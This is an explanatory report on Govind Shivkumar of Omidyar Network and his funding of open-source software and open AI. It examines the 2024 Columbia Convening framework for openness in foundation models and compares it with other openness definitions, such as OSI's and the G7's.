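# Govind Shivkumar on openness in foundation models and open AI ecosystems

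## Govind Shivkumar's work and the meaning of open AI

Govind Shivkumar is a director at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Pam Omidyar started in 2004. He oversees investments in AI companies and grants for open-source software, data governance and AI in the public interest. With fifteen others, he also co-wrote a 2024 paper on openness in foundation models, the large, adaptable AI models that underlie products such as chatbots. "Open" AI, loosely, is AI whose working parts outsiders can obtain, inspect and reuse. Even people who favour openness disagree about which parts must be available and on what terms.

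A funder's view of openness matters because philanthropies can pay for open AI work that has no commercial sponsor. A developer earns nothing from the download of a free model, and companies that release models usually have commercial reasons for doing so. *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2025) describes how open-source AI began as a scientific pursuit and became a cornerstone of the industry, with over a million repositories of open software and open models on the sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face. Philanthropic sums have also become large, and Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* includes Omidyar Network among the organisations it profiles. Omidyar Network's typical investment is much smaller, averaging $205,000 in 2023 and 2024 according to its *Who We Are* page. That will not train a leading model,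 though it might pay for a dataset, a new licence or a few people working on policy. With investments of that size, a lot depends on what the person choosing the projects takes "open" to mean.

### From banking to open source

Shivkumar's biographies come from organisations that employed him or invited him to speak, and they differ in small ways. His current title is very probably "Director, Programs", which Omidyar Network gives on its undated staff page, *Govind Shivkumar*. This appears to be the most recent biography, and it lists Anthropic, in which Omidyar Network invested in 2024, among his recent investments. Project Liberty's conference biography from November 2024, also titled *Govind Shivkumar*, still gives his older title, Director of Responsible Technology, which he had used since at least August 2021.

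Shivkumar took a commerce degree at the University of Mumbai, qualified as a chartered accountant and later completed an executive programme in management at the University of California, Berkeley. Some biographies shorten this to "alumnus of UC Berkeley", which can suggest a full degree. According to Omidyar Network India's *Govind Shivkumar*, an undated page from his early years with the organisation, he advised clients across Asia-Pacific on mergers and capital structure as an analyst at Citigroup. At Unitus Capital, a firm that supports businesses with social and environmental aims, he worked on the stock-market listing of SKS, an Indian microfinance lender, and on Bandhan Bank's first institutional fundraising. He then became an investment manager at LGT Impact, part of the LGT Group, a private banking and asset management business owned by a royal family. His deals there involved a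 lender to small businesses and a chain of dental clinics, among others.

The biographies differ on how long this phase lasted. Omidyar Network's gives him a decade at LGT. Carnegie Endowment's *Govind Shivkumar*, also undated, gives a little over ten years of investing at LGT and Unitus combined. OpenForum Europe's *Govind Shivkumar*, from 2023, gives more than fifteen years, but that includes his time at Omidyar Network. The Carnegie and OpenForum biographies both list roughly twenty deals and seven exits (sales of a stake).

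Shivkumar's work at Omidyar Network began with digital identity, the systems that states and companies use to verify online that people are who they claim to be. That work led him to MOSIP, the Modular Open Source Identity Platform. Biometric Update's *Understanding MOSIP* (2026) describes it as an initiative that helps countries build functional digital identity systems, and uses Morocco, Ethiopia, Uganda, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka as case studies. Carnegie Endowment credits Shivkumar with a significant role in founding MOSIP, says 14 countries are implementing it, and lists him as a member of its executive committee. The latest dated evidence of his committee membership is from 2023, and his current staff page doesn't mention MOSIP, so he may have stepped down.

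The Carnegie Endowment also credits him with establishing Omidyar Network's open-source practice, which supports open-source software and the people who maintain it. He helped found the Open Source Policy Network at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The Atlantic Council's *Research and reports* describes the network as a group of open-source developers, maintainers and other interested parties, brought together to develop a community-led strategy. Alongside his job, he is a nonresident scholar in the technology and international affairs programme at Carnegie, another Washington think tank. In 2023 he chaired a group on disinformation at the United Nations' Oslo Governance Centre.

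AI was a late addition to Shivkumar's work. His 2023 biographies list open-source software, technical standards, cybersecurity, digital public goods (open software, data, models, standards and content that meet set criteria for public benefit) and Web3, the movement to build internet services on blockchains. The Carnegie Endowment's also lists generative AI. His current staff page lists late-stage AI companies first, then open source, data governance and public interest AI, and omits Web3. Omidyar Network now names Web3 among the areas it does not fund and focuses on the United States. His portfolio has changed with his employer's strategy, so changes in what he funds may not reflect changes in his own views.

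### A company and a foundation

Omidyar Network consists legally of a 501(c)(3) foundation, which is a charity under US tax law, and a limited liability company. It makes grants to nonprofits, either for particular projects or as unrestricted support. It can also use the company to buy stakes in for-profit start-ups and to fund nonprofits that are not public charities, such as 501(c)(4) "social welfare organizations".

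Grants and investments give a funder different relationships with the recipient. Omidyar Network says that its grantees keep complete control over their programmes, priorities and public statements. When it invests in a company, its staff may sit on the board, where they share in governance but not management, and it can gain if the company does well. Shivkumar works on both grants and investments, and so can support a nonprofit that publishes everything about its models while overseeing a stake in a company that keeps its models private.

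### Why "open source" fits AI badly

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs fit the data. Anyone with the finished weights and the necessary hardware can run and modify the model. The main distinctions in the debate over open AI depend on who gets the weights and what comes with them.

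A closed model's weights are not available to outsiders, who can use the model only by sending requests to a service run by the developer or a partner. Anthropic's Claude is a current example. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. Meta's Llama 2 is a well-known example. The narrower term "open-weight" is useful because such a model may not be open source. In July 2023 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected that Llama 2's licence was not open source.

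Open-source AI, the disputed label, means AI that anyone may use, study, modify and share. People disagree about how much a developer must release before those freedoms are real. OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI first released in February 2024, is one of the more open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) reports that the release included the full datasets, the training and evaluation code, the training logs and more than 500 snapshots of the weights taken during training. Newer models have overtaken both Llama 2 and the first OLMo, but the difference in what their developers released still illustrates the difference between the two terms.

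The label came from software, where it has a fairly clear meaning. A programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into a program a machine can run. Anyone with the source can find the line that causes a fault, change it, recompile the program and check the result. The tools and the product are also separable, so a programmer can compile proprietary code with an open-source compiler, or open-source code with a proprietary one. MOSIP is open in this sense, since a government can take the code, adapt it to its own rules and run it.

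No file in a foundation model plays the role that source code plays in software. People run the weights, but these are numbers that nobody wrote, and no line in them is responsible for a given answer. The training code is ordinary, readable software, but it determines little about the model's behaviour until it is run on the data. The data shaped that behaviour but cannot itself be run. Basdevant and colleagues, including Shivkumar, conclude that the idea of modifying the source code, which is central to the software definition, becomes "fuzzy". They leave open whether the dataset should count as the source or whether the model itself is the better thing to modify.

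Developers disagree about whether a model's training data is part of its source. Some compare training to compilation, which makes the dataset part of the source. In their view, weights released without data are like a compiled program released without its code, usable but hard to modify. Others answer that people often modify models without the original data by fine-tuning them, which means training the finished weights a little further on new examples. For many purposes, that is all the modification anyone wants.

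Which side looks right depends on the change a person has in mind. A hospital that wants an open-weight model to write in the style of its discharge letters can fine-tune the model on its own letters, without the original dataset. But suppose the training data contained fraudulent records, or the records of someone who has since withdrawn consent. Basdevant and colleagues note that there seems to be no trivial way to remove such information from a trained model short of retraining the whole system. The hospital couldn't do that with the weights alone, because it would need the data, the code and a great deal of computing power.

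Licences raise a similar difficulty. Lawyers drafted open-source licences for code, but weights are closer to data, and Basdevant and colleagues warn that a licence suited to code may be inadequate for weights. Cost is a further problem. Anyone may legally retrain a model whose developer has published everything, but few can afford the specialised chips, so full release does not by itself end the advantage of well-resourced laboratories. Some projects are trying to make model development more like software development by exploring whether outside contributors could submit small corrections to a model's weights, which maintainers would merge as they merge patches to code.

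Basdevant and colleagues found that people with otherwise differing views agree that access to the software code does not guarantee that anyone can inspect or reproduce a model, and that open weights are not necessarily open source. A funder who promises to support "open AI" therefore hasn't specified what the money will pay for.

### What counts as evidence for his views

Shivkumar's views on openness in AI are harder to establish than his job title. The evidence consists of statements he signed or made himself, the paper he wrote with fifteen others, and his employer's statements.

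Shivkumar's own words are the best evidence of his views, but few are known and most predate his work on AI. In *Growing demand for digital public infrastructure requires coordinated investment*, Shivkumar (2021) wrote about the basic systems, such as digital identity, payments and data exchange, on which a state's other services depend. He argued that the countries that coped better with the pandemic often had such systems already, and that governments and donors should fund them together before the next emergency. He also warned that building systems for a whole society without putting ethics first was "a fool's errand at best; at worst it's catastrophic". The article does not discuss AI, and much of it reports the conclusions of others, including a Harvard white paper that Omidyar Network had funded.

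The article closest to the subject of open AI appeared in June 2022. It argues that hospitals and banks run on open-source software maintained by underfunded, worn-out volunteers, and that philanthropies should help pay for its upkeep. It cites Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used open-source security software that came to light in 2014, but argues that closed systems are perennially vulnerable too, so the software should stay open and its defence should be funded. This argument may not carry over to AI, because the article concerns software that people can patch and came out months before ChatGPT. The article's authorship is also less clear than that of the 2021 piece. The version on the organisation's site, Omidyar Network's *It's in everyone's interest to sustain our open digital future* (2022), has no byline and uses "we" throughout to mean the organisation. The Living Library, a digest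 of writing on governance, credits the text to Shivkumar and Krasodomski-Jones in *It's in Everyone's Interest to Sustain our Open Digital Future*. It is fair to treat the argument as one that Shivkumar helped to make, in his employer's voice.

In *Open Source Communities in the DPI Ecosystem*, a May 2023 podcast interview with The Fletcher Forum, Shivkumar discussed the role of open-source communities in digital public infrastructure and how to govern and finance them. His suggested reading included *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, a classic account of open-source development, and works on paying for open software as infrastructure. These suggestions show his interests but are weak evidence of what he concluded from the reading.

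Shivkumar co-authored the 2024 paper on AI, but it is limited evidence of his own views because it grew out of a meeting of more than forty people. His co-authors worked at Meta, the Linux Foundation, Princeton University, the Open Source Initiative and Mozilla, among other places. Mozilla, one of the meeting's two hosts, wrote in *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* that the participants had "very divergent views and motivations". Some valued openness for its own sake and others as a means to competition, privacy or workers' rights. Such a group can agree on how to describe the issues more easily than on what to aim for, and the paper deliberately stops short of a definitive list of requirements for openness. Shivkumar's co-authorship is good evidence that he accepted the paper's broad commitments, such as that openness deserves defending and that safety must be a core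 consideration. It does not show which of the many benefits in the paper he would put first, or where he stands on the disputes it leaves unsettled, including whether developers should release the most advanced models at all.

Omidyar Network's own statements are the most specific about AI but the hardest to attribute to Shivkumar. In *Governance of Tech*, the organisation backs digital public goods and "responsible open-source approaches". The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Omidyar Network* sets out plans to support open training datasets and to press for openness in public AI, meaning AI infrastructure and models funded and governed for public benefit. Both documents closely match his portfolio, and he may well have written some of the wording, but neither names him.

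No one person makes the organisation's decisions, either. Programme and policy staff lead on individual awards, within priorities that the executive team approves for several years at a time, and a committee that includes board members may review an award, depending on its size and type. More than one person is credited with the Anthropic investment. Shivkumar's staff page lists it as one of his recent investments, while Milken Institute's *Mike Kubzansky* describes the chief executive of the time as leading the group of philanthropies that made it. Both can be accurate, since a director may handle a deal that the chief executive has championed. According to Associated Press' *New CEO at Omidyar Network, Which Seeks to Loosen Silicon Valley's Grip* (2026), Michele Jawando was to take over as chief executive in April 2026. Any new priorities would reshape Shivkumar's portfolio whether or not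 he shared them.

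## The Columbia Convening framework for openness in foundation models

The 2024 paper that Shivkumar co-wrote offers a way to describe how open an AI release is without deciding which releases should be called "open". Basdevant and colleagues divide an AI product into parts and ask whether outsiders can get each part and on what terms.

The project grew out of an open letter about AI safety that Camille François of Columbia University drafted with Mark Surman and Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla in October 2023, just before the UK's AI Safety Summit. The letter presented openness as an antidote to the dangers of AI, and more than 1,800 people signed it, according to *Openness as Antidote*, published by Columbia's Institute of Global Politics. On 29 February 2024, the institute and Mozilla held the Columbia Convening, where people from AI companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society tried to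 work out what "open" should mean for AI. A subgroup had prepared a background document. Two summaries followed, one technical and one for policymakers, and the paper came out in May. The hosts held a second convening, on openness and safety, that November, which François, Bdeir and Péran (2024) announced in *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety*.

Basdevant and colleagues do not say what each author contributed or name the members of the subgroup. Shivkumar is listed fifteenth of sixteen authors, but most of the names after the first three are in alphabetical order, so his position does not indicate his share of the work. He may have shaped the framework or only commented on drafts.

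The framework changed between the meeting and the paper. Marda (2024), in *Technical Readout*, listed guardrails with datasets, code and weights as things a developer could release. In the paper, safeguards are instead a property that any part of a product can have. Participants had also suggested covering hardware and firmware, and the paper has a layer for them.

### The model, the system and their attributes

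The model stack consists of the datasets, code and weights that make up a model. Basdevant and colleagues list 15 components.

| Group | Components |
|---|---|
| Datasets (4) | Pre-training data, evaluation data, supervised fine-tuning data, preference data |
| Code (7) | Data processing, training, fine-tuning, inference, evaluation, supporting libraries, model architecture |
| Weights (4) | Base weights, intermediate checkpoints, weights adapted to particular tasks, compressed weights |

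Pre-training data is the large body of material, often a snapshot of the web, from which a model first learns. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples and on preference data, which records the answers people liked better. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved partway through training, and inference code runs the finished model. Some models don't have all of these components. For example, a model that wasn't trained on preferences has no preference data to release, so a missing component does not always mean that the developer withheld it.

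The system stack adds the infrastructure underneath the model, such as chips, storage and compilers, and the product built on top of it. The product includes the user interface, system prompts (standing instructions to the model), and the usage data the operator collects. The EU's AI Act also distinguishes models from systems, since a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A company can add a private content filter and interface to an open-weight model and sell a chatbot whose users can inspect almost nothing.

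Three attributes apply across both stacks: documentation, safeguards and licensing. The licence on a model's weights, for example, is an attribute of that component. Documentation includes where a dataset came from and what instructions its human labellers followed. Safeguards include content filters, rules on acceptable use, early release to a few testers, and ways for people to report harm. On licensing, Basdevant and colleagues cite research that found the licence "unspecified" for more than 70% of popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face.

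The paper bases this scheme on four tenets. First, openness needs to be examined in whole systems as well as in models. Second, different forms of openness need different names, such as "open data" and "open weights". Third, people need to agree more on the benefits and risks of opening each part, and on how to do it. Fourth, safety must be a core consideration, and nobody can determine whether a model is safe without examining the setting in which people use it.

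Basdevant and colleagues also list fifteen possible benefits of openness, including reproducible research, education, the discovery of security flaws, cheaper public procurement, independence from a single supplier, stronger competition, and recourse for people harmed by an automated decision. Different benefits depend on different components. For example, a city that wants to avoid relying on one supplier needs weights it can run on its own machines, while a researcher who studies hate speech in training data needs the data and may not need the weights. Openness can therefore be a poor choice for one goal, such as security, and still be valuable for another, such as competition.

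An appendix lists the benefits of opening each component. Checkpoints let researchers study how a model changes during training, and preference data lets them see how developers steered its behaviour. A funder usually starts with a goal instead and asks which components to pay for. Marda reported that participants wanted a guide organised that way, but the paper leaves it to future work.

### Why there is no pass mark

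Basdevant and colleagues sort earlier attempts to measure openness into three groups. Gradient approaches place releases on a scale, such as Irene Solaiman's 2023 scale of six levels, which runs from fully closed, through access to a hosted service, to fully open. Scoring approaches add up criteria. Researchers at Radboud University checked chatbots against 13, and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100. Binary approaches, such as the Open Source Initiative's, count a model as open only if it meets set conditions. The sorting is rough in places. For example, the paper classes the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework as binary, although it has three classes.

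People can also misread what a score measures. OpenUK, a British body that campaigns for open technology, reported in July 2026 that IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the latest Stanford index, from December 2025, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Both Chinese companies are well known for releasing open-weight models, but the index rewards companies for disclosing how they build and distribute their models, and a company can release a model's weights while disclosing little of that.

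Basdevant and colleagues set no threshold because they wanted a common description that others could build definitions on. Any threshold would also have favoured some participants' aims over others. Requiring full training data would exclude models that a small firm can run and adapt, but requiring only weights would allow models that no outsider could reproduce to count as "open".

### OLMo and DeepSeek R1 compared

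Two releases show how the framework works. The first OLMo release, from the Allen Institute for AI, included data, code and weights, so it has entries in all three groups. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with weights under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use. According to OpenUK, however, the company did not share the training data. That rules out pre-training, fine-tuning and preference data, which are three of the four dataset components, so R1 could score at most 12 out of 15.

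Newer models differ in much the same way. OpenUK describes the European Open Source AI Index, which breaks models into 14 components and marks each as open, partially open or closed. In July 2026 the index covered 123 models, with OLMo 3 near the top and Llama, Mistral and Qwen well below it.

R1 scores 12 out of 15, but the three components it lacks may be the ones that matter. Without them, for example, a hospital could not retrain the model to remove a patient's records.

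A simple count also gives every component the same value, though some are easier to recreate than others. Anyone who has the base weights can make compressed versions, and programmers can write their own inference code or, as OECD's *AI Openness* (2025) points out, generate it with a chatbot. But nobody can reconstruct a complete pre-training dataset from the weights. A developer who publishes all the code scores 11 by adding either all the weights or all the data, but not both. A small company could use the model almost at once if it had the weights, but with only the code and data it would first have to pay to train the model itself.

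Even the total of 15 is somewhat arbitrary, because the paper's appendix describes items missing from the main list, such as evaluation prompts and the weights of reward models, which developers use to grade a model's answers during training.

Counting released components leaves out their attributes, such as licence terms. Llama 2 and R1 would each get a mark for releasing weights. But Llama 2's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek a separate licence from Meta, and it forbids anyone to use the model's outputs to improve other large language models. R1's MIT licence has no such conditions.

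The framework focuses on systems whose weights people can at least download, so it is little help in judging closed-model developers such as Anthropic, one of the better-known investments in Shivkumar's portfolio. These developers can still publish detailed documentation, which NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, regards as a way to make closed models more transparent.

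### Where others draw the line

A purely descriptive framework cannot stop a company from calling its model open based on one component, a practice known as open-washing. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad et al., 2024) is meant to prevent this. It separates two ideas that are often conflated: completeness, which is about which components a developer releases, and openness, which is about whether each component has a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The framework lists 16 components, plus a file that records what a release contains and under which licences.

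They also want code released under an open-source licence and weights under an open-data or open-content licence. They argue that the popular MIT and Apache 2.0 licences are a poor fit for weights because most such licences neither mention data nor address the right to modify and redistribute a model's parameters. No court had tested this when they wrote. R1's weights are under the MIT licence, so on this view even a very permissive release leaves some legal doubt.

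Basdevant and colleagues present the Linux Foundation's framework, which sorts releases into three classes, as a set of standards that can be added to their own description. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, instead starts from the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system. It requires developers to release the weights, the training code and detailed information about the training data, though not always the data itself. The initiative had taken part in the convening, and in *Exploring openness in AI* it called the resulting paper "a welcome addition" to its work on the definition.

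Few developers have met that standard. In July 2026, OpenUK counted 25 organisations and 170 individuals as endorsers, but only five models that had passed the initiative's validation. Llama, Mistral's models and R1 all fall short. OpenUK has a stake in this argument because it partnered with Meta to launch Llama 2, but it took the endorsement figures from the initiative's website. A rival Open Weights Definition, which appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, guarantees only the freedoms to use and share.

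Governments then tried to standardize the terms. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of large, wealthy democracies, approved *G7 Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language*. They described openness as a spectrum, named four tiers, and asked anyone who calls an AI "open" to state which components are available. All these schemes differ mainly in how they treat training data.

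| Label | What the developer releases | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Model Openness Framework, Class III | Architecture, weights and basic documentation | Not required |
| Model Openness Framework, Class II | Class III items, plus code to train, evaluate and run the model | Key datasets |
| Model Openness Framework, Class I | Class II items, plus a research paper, checkpoints and logs | Raw training datasets |
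| Open Source AI Definition | Weights and training code | Detailed information |
| G7 Weights Available AI | Weights and deployment code, with restrictions on use | Not required |
| G7 Open Weights AI | Weights and deployment code, under an open-source licence | Not required |
| G7 Open Source AI | Weights, deployment code and training code | All, unless sharing is legally or technically impossible |
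| G7 Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, deployment code and training code | All |

On the G7's scale, Llama 2 is Weights Available. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 would count as Open Weights because it has an Apache 2.0 licence. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 has a modified MIT licence, so its tier depends on whether the modifications restrict use.

The Open Source Initiative, which has the best-known binary definition of open-source AI, helped to draft the G7's graded definition over three months. It accepts that the G7 text is stricter than its own definition about when a developer may withhold training data. After the G7's announcement, the technology analyst firm RedMonk also concluded that open-source AI would need to be defined along a spectrum.

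This history largely supports the decision in 2024 to describe openness rather than define it. The Open Source Initiative's definition was demanding, and the most widely used open-weight models did not meet it. When G7 ministers wanted a shared language, they chose degrees of openness, but they also attached conditions to each tier, which Basdevant and colleagues had declined to do. A public body that wants to buy "open" AI needs a label that excludes some systems, and a list of components can't provide one. The G7's labels are not binding, and the ministers acknowledged that the meaning of "open-weight" and "open source AI" remains contested.

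### When an open model is no use to anyone

Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, object to assessing openness only by components, documentation and licences. They distinguish between the properties of a release, the actions it allows and the effects people hope for. For instance, a licence may permit anyone to modify a model, but most people cannot afford the computing power needed to do so. Paris and Rismani call this a failure of openness.

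Paris and Rismani's approach comes from system safety, a branch of engineering used for aircraft and cars. It treats safety as a product of how parts, people and institutions interact, so a system can fail even when each part works as intended. They apply it to a hypothetical organisation that builds a language model for a minority community's dialect. The organisation releases the weights, code, data and documentation, and lets anyone use and change them. It hopes that local schools and civic bodies will adapt the model and gain more control over the technology they use.

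Several obstacles could defeat that hope, and almost none of them would appear in a list of released components. The community may lack money or technical skill, and regulations may restrict its digital infrastructure. People may not know that "open source" means they can download the model and change it. If someone else owns the training dataset, speakers of the dialect may have no way to remove their data from it. Even if local institutions adapt the model, they may lack the staff to maintain it and so stay dependent on the organisation that built it.

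The 2024 paper already covers part of the criticism. Its system stack includes chips and other infrastructure, and Basdevant and colleagues recognise that computing is expensive. Paris and Rismani cite the paper only on how AI differs from ordinary software, so their criticism was not aimed at it specifically. It still applies, because the framework includes chips but does not cover whether a particular community can afford them.

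It seems better to keep "open" as a description of the release, which anyone can check, and to ask separately whether the release will help the people it is meant for. If openness depended on the audience, the same files could be open to a university and closed to a village school, and their status could change with the price of chips. A developer could not know at the time of release whether the label was accurate. Developers also don't know everyone who will use their work, and the 2024 paper lists fostering uses nobody had imagined as one of the fifteen benefits of openness.

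A grant-maker needs to ask that separate question before paying for a release. Paris and Rismani give some useful prompts, such as who will maintain the system and who controls the data. But they have not tried their approach on real releases, so it is unclear how often it would catch a failure in advance.

### Influence on policy

The paper's documented influence on policy is slight. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla all referred to the convening when the NTIA asked for public comments on open-weight models in early 2024. Basdevant and colleagues cite those comments in the paper, so the four organisations were drawing on the meeting rather than the finished text. When the agency published its report that July, its discussion of "the spectrum of model openness" cited Solaiman's work but not the Columbia paper. The OECD primer of 2025 uses the Model Openness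 Framework and a draft of the Open Source Initiative's definition, but does not cite the Columbia paper.

The closest match is a definition. Marda recorded that some participants in the convening understood openness as "the broad public availability of key artifacts and documentation from AI systems". Two years later, the OECD wrote a discussion paper for the G7, *Benefits of AI openness*, which examines openness at each layer of an "AI stack". According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, the paper defines openness as the broad public availability of, and ease of access to, key artefacts and documentation across that stack. The similar wording suggests that the OECD borrowed from the convening, although both texts may have drawn on a common source. If the OECD did borrow it, the phrase came from the convening's technical summary, which Marda wrote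 and which does not list Shivkumar among its reviewers.

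## Funding open software and open AI at Omidyar Network

Shivkumar explains most fully why he thinks open-source software needs funding in a June 2022 article that the Living Library credits to him and Alex Krasodomski-Jones. The article introduced *The Open Road*, a report by the think tank Demos that Omidyar Network had supported.

### Why philanthropies should pay for open software

The argument begins with how much depends on open-source software and open standards. Open standards such as HTML, the common format for web pages, let different products exchange data. Companies and governments benefit from open-source software because they can adopt and change it instead of building their own.

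Shivkumar and Krasodomski-Jones compare the volunteers who do most of the maintenance to firefighters whom a city expects to work without proper equipment, pay or sleep. The comparison implies that people who rely on the software pay too little for its upkeep. Philanthropies should therefore support developers, pay for code security audits, and strengthen the nonprofits that look after standards.

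The claim that users underpay is the least well supported, because the article gives no figures for what companies contribute. Some contribute a lot, such as the large technology firms that employ many of the people who write the Linux kernel. The claim is more convincing for small components that are used in thousands of products but that no single company feels responsible for.

Even if users underpay, charities should not necessarily cover the difference. A bank can afford to maintain the software it relies on, and a grant may spare it the expense. The usual reply is that every user benefits from a repair no matter who pays for it, so each waits for the others to pay. Some recommendations the article takes from *The Open Road* would get users to pay more. One is to help developers persuade their employers to fund open source. Another is to study how governments could use their purchasing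 rules and "software bills of materials", which list a product's components so that buyers can see which volunteer projects it depends on.

Some of the article's most striking language comes from other sources. The article closes with a warning, quoted from *The Open Road*, that the open ecosystem could die slowly and leave the web to a few states and corporations. Two more passages are in quotation marks without a named source, including the claim that openness brings more innovation and fewer overlooked security flaws. Shivkumar evidently endorsed these claims but probably didn't write them. The lines about hospitals, banks and a field run largely by volunteers also closely follow an earlier announcement by a group of funders.

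### Grants and pooled funds

That announcement, Ford Foundation's *Major Philanthropies Tackle Inequality by Strengthening How Open Source Code is Developed*, covered $1.3 million in funding for 13 research projects on digital infrastructure. The money came from Ford, Omidyar Network, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Open Society Foundations and a Mozilla programme. The announcement is undated, but it is probably from 2020 or the first half of 2021, because it mentions Covid-19 and calls Shivkumar a "principal", a title he no longer held by August 2021.

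The projects received an average of $100,000 each. One examined how contributors' perceptions of unfair treatment affect whether open-source projects survive. Another looked at how public-private cooperation in India could support software for government services. Shivkumar said in the announcement that such work helps technology promote "liberty and well-being" while "building in safeguards".

A later grant followed the discovery of a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that programmers use to record what their software is doing. The flaw became public in December 2021 and affected products around the world. The Institute for Security and Technology said in *IST announces new support from Omidyar Network* (2023) that it would use Log4j as a case study and develop a framework for securing open-source software. It planned research, meetings, a working group and awareness campaigns. In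 the announcement, Shivkumar said the safety of open source "cannot be emphasized enough", since power grids and hospitals rely on it.

Both grants paid people to study the maintenance problem, but neither paid volunteers to maintain software, which the firefighter comparison seems to call for. Omidyar Network also had partners closer to that work, including the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which arranges security audits for open-source projects.

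Shivkumar has also helped set up funds that pool money from several donors. His biography on Omidyar Network's website lists four: CoDevelop, the FOSS (free and open-source software) Sustainability Fund, the Digital Infrastructure Fund and the Data Empowerment Fund.

In a pooled fund, donors pay into one account, usually held by a host organisation, and agree on what the money is for. A single team or committee then chooses the recipients. If five foundations each contribute $200,000, a software project can apply once for part of the $1 million and write one report, instead of dealing with five foundations separately. Each foundation has a say in how the fund spends the whole million, but gives up the final decision on its own $200,000. It is also hard to tell what any one donor's money achieved.

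According to his biography, Shivkumar specialises in "blended capital" funds, which mix money that seeks a return with money that does not. Typically, donors agree to bear the first losses so that more cautious investors will join. The biography doesn't say which of the four funds work this way.

CoDevelop is the easiest of the four to identify. The World Economic Forum's profile *CV Madhukar* describes it as a global fund that helps countries build digital public infrastructure. Madhukar, its chief executive, is a former managing director at Omidyar Network. The fund closely matches Shivkumar's 2021 proposal that governments and donors jointly fund such systems.

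### The move into AI

Omidyar Network set out its approach to AI in a 2023 paper, *Bending Generative AI’s Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future*. It said that power over technology should not belong to a few, "whether corporations, governments, or the wealthy". It promised to support alternatives such as "public options" (services that government provides or funds alongside private ones) and "open-source infrastructure". It also wanted stronger regulation, better auditing and a say for workers. It warned that society had only two or three years before models became too sophisticated to audit or inspect, a period that has now largely passed.

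Omidyar Network (2023) announced an initial $30 million for generative AI that December. The money was meant to bring more people into decisions about AI, promote competition and alternatives to the dominant companies, and help workers share in the gains. The work on competition included open-source models, but also research on concentrated power by the AI Now Institute, proposals for public options from Economic Security Project Action, and venture capital funds that back companies in areas such as medical diagnosis and chip design. The $30 million was therefore not all for open AI.

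Focus groups that Omidyar Network commissioned also influenced the choice of projects. Participants wanted immediate harms, such as racial bias and deepfakes, addressed before existential risk, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

Two AI organisations in Shivkumar's portfolio are especially relevant to openness. EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that publishes models and training datasets. Humane Intelligence tests AI systems, including by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail. A group like this can test a closed model through its public service, so it promotes outside scrutiny without needing the model's weights to be released.

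In its entry with the Digital Public Goods Alliance, Omidyar Network pledges to support open training datasets through groups such as EleutherAI, help develop new data licences, and coordinate other donors. It also plans to press for open models and data in publicly funded AI and to help shape a proposed International Fund for Public AI. The alliance's site lists all these activities as "Planning".

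Few of the available descriptions give amounts.

| Recipient or purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 13 digital infrastructure research projects | Probably 2020 or 2021 | $1.3 million from all funders; Omidyar Network's share not stated |
| Institute for Security and Technology | January 2023 | Not stated |
| Four pooled funds | Not stated | Not stated |
| Generative AI commitment | December 2023 | $30 million; no breakdown by recipient |
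| Humane Intelligence | By December 2023 | Not stated |
| EleutherAI | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pledges to the Digital Public Goods Alliance | Not stated | Not stated |

The same documents contain even less about results. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-founded Humane Intelligence, said that Omidyar Network's seed funding had already helped the organization design red-teaming exercises. Her statement is a grantee's account in the funder's own press release, and it describes an activity rather than an effect on AI systems.

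### Small grants and expensive models

The 2022 argument works for software because the scarce resource is people's time. A modest grant can pay a maintainer for a year or fund an audit, and everyone who uses the software benefits. Leading AI models also require enormous amounts of computing, and companies rather than volunteers make most of the widely used open-weight models. Newer models soon overtake these open-weight models, so a funder trying to keep one competitive would have to pay for training repeatedly.

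Omidyar Network cannot compete at that scale. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). At that rate, it takes in Omidyar Network's entire initial commitment to generative AI, $30 million, about every four hours. Revenue gives an idea of what a leading developer can afford, though it is not the same as training cost.

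The argument applies better to the parts of AI that depend mainly on labour. People have to collect and document data, work out who owns it and draft suitable licences. Training data is also the component that developers of open-weight models most often withhold, so EleutherAI is a sensible choice for a funder with limited money. Evaluation also suits such a funder, since testing a model costs far less than training one.

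However, an open dataset may be most useful to the companies that need charity least. A closed developer can train on it and keep the weights private, while a small nonprofit with the same data may not have the chips to use it. The 2022 article criticised companies for benefiting from open software without paying enough for it. With open data, those companies could also use a charity's work to improve products that compete with open models. New licences might set conditions on such use, but it isn't clear how anyone would enforce them once a model had been trained on the data.

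Omidyar Network's work on public AI is another way to address the cost problem. A foundation can't pay for a national computing centre, but it can pay a few people to argue that models built with public money should be open. A small grant can influence a much larger budget this way if a government agrees, but otherwise it produces only policy papers.

### The Anthropic shares

Anthropic is the investment in Shivkumar's portfolio hardest to reconcile with openness, because its models are closed. The purchase took place in March 2024, within weeks of the Columbia Convening on openness.

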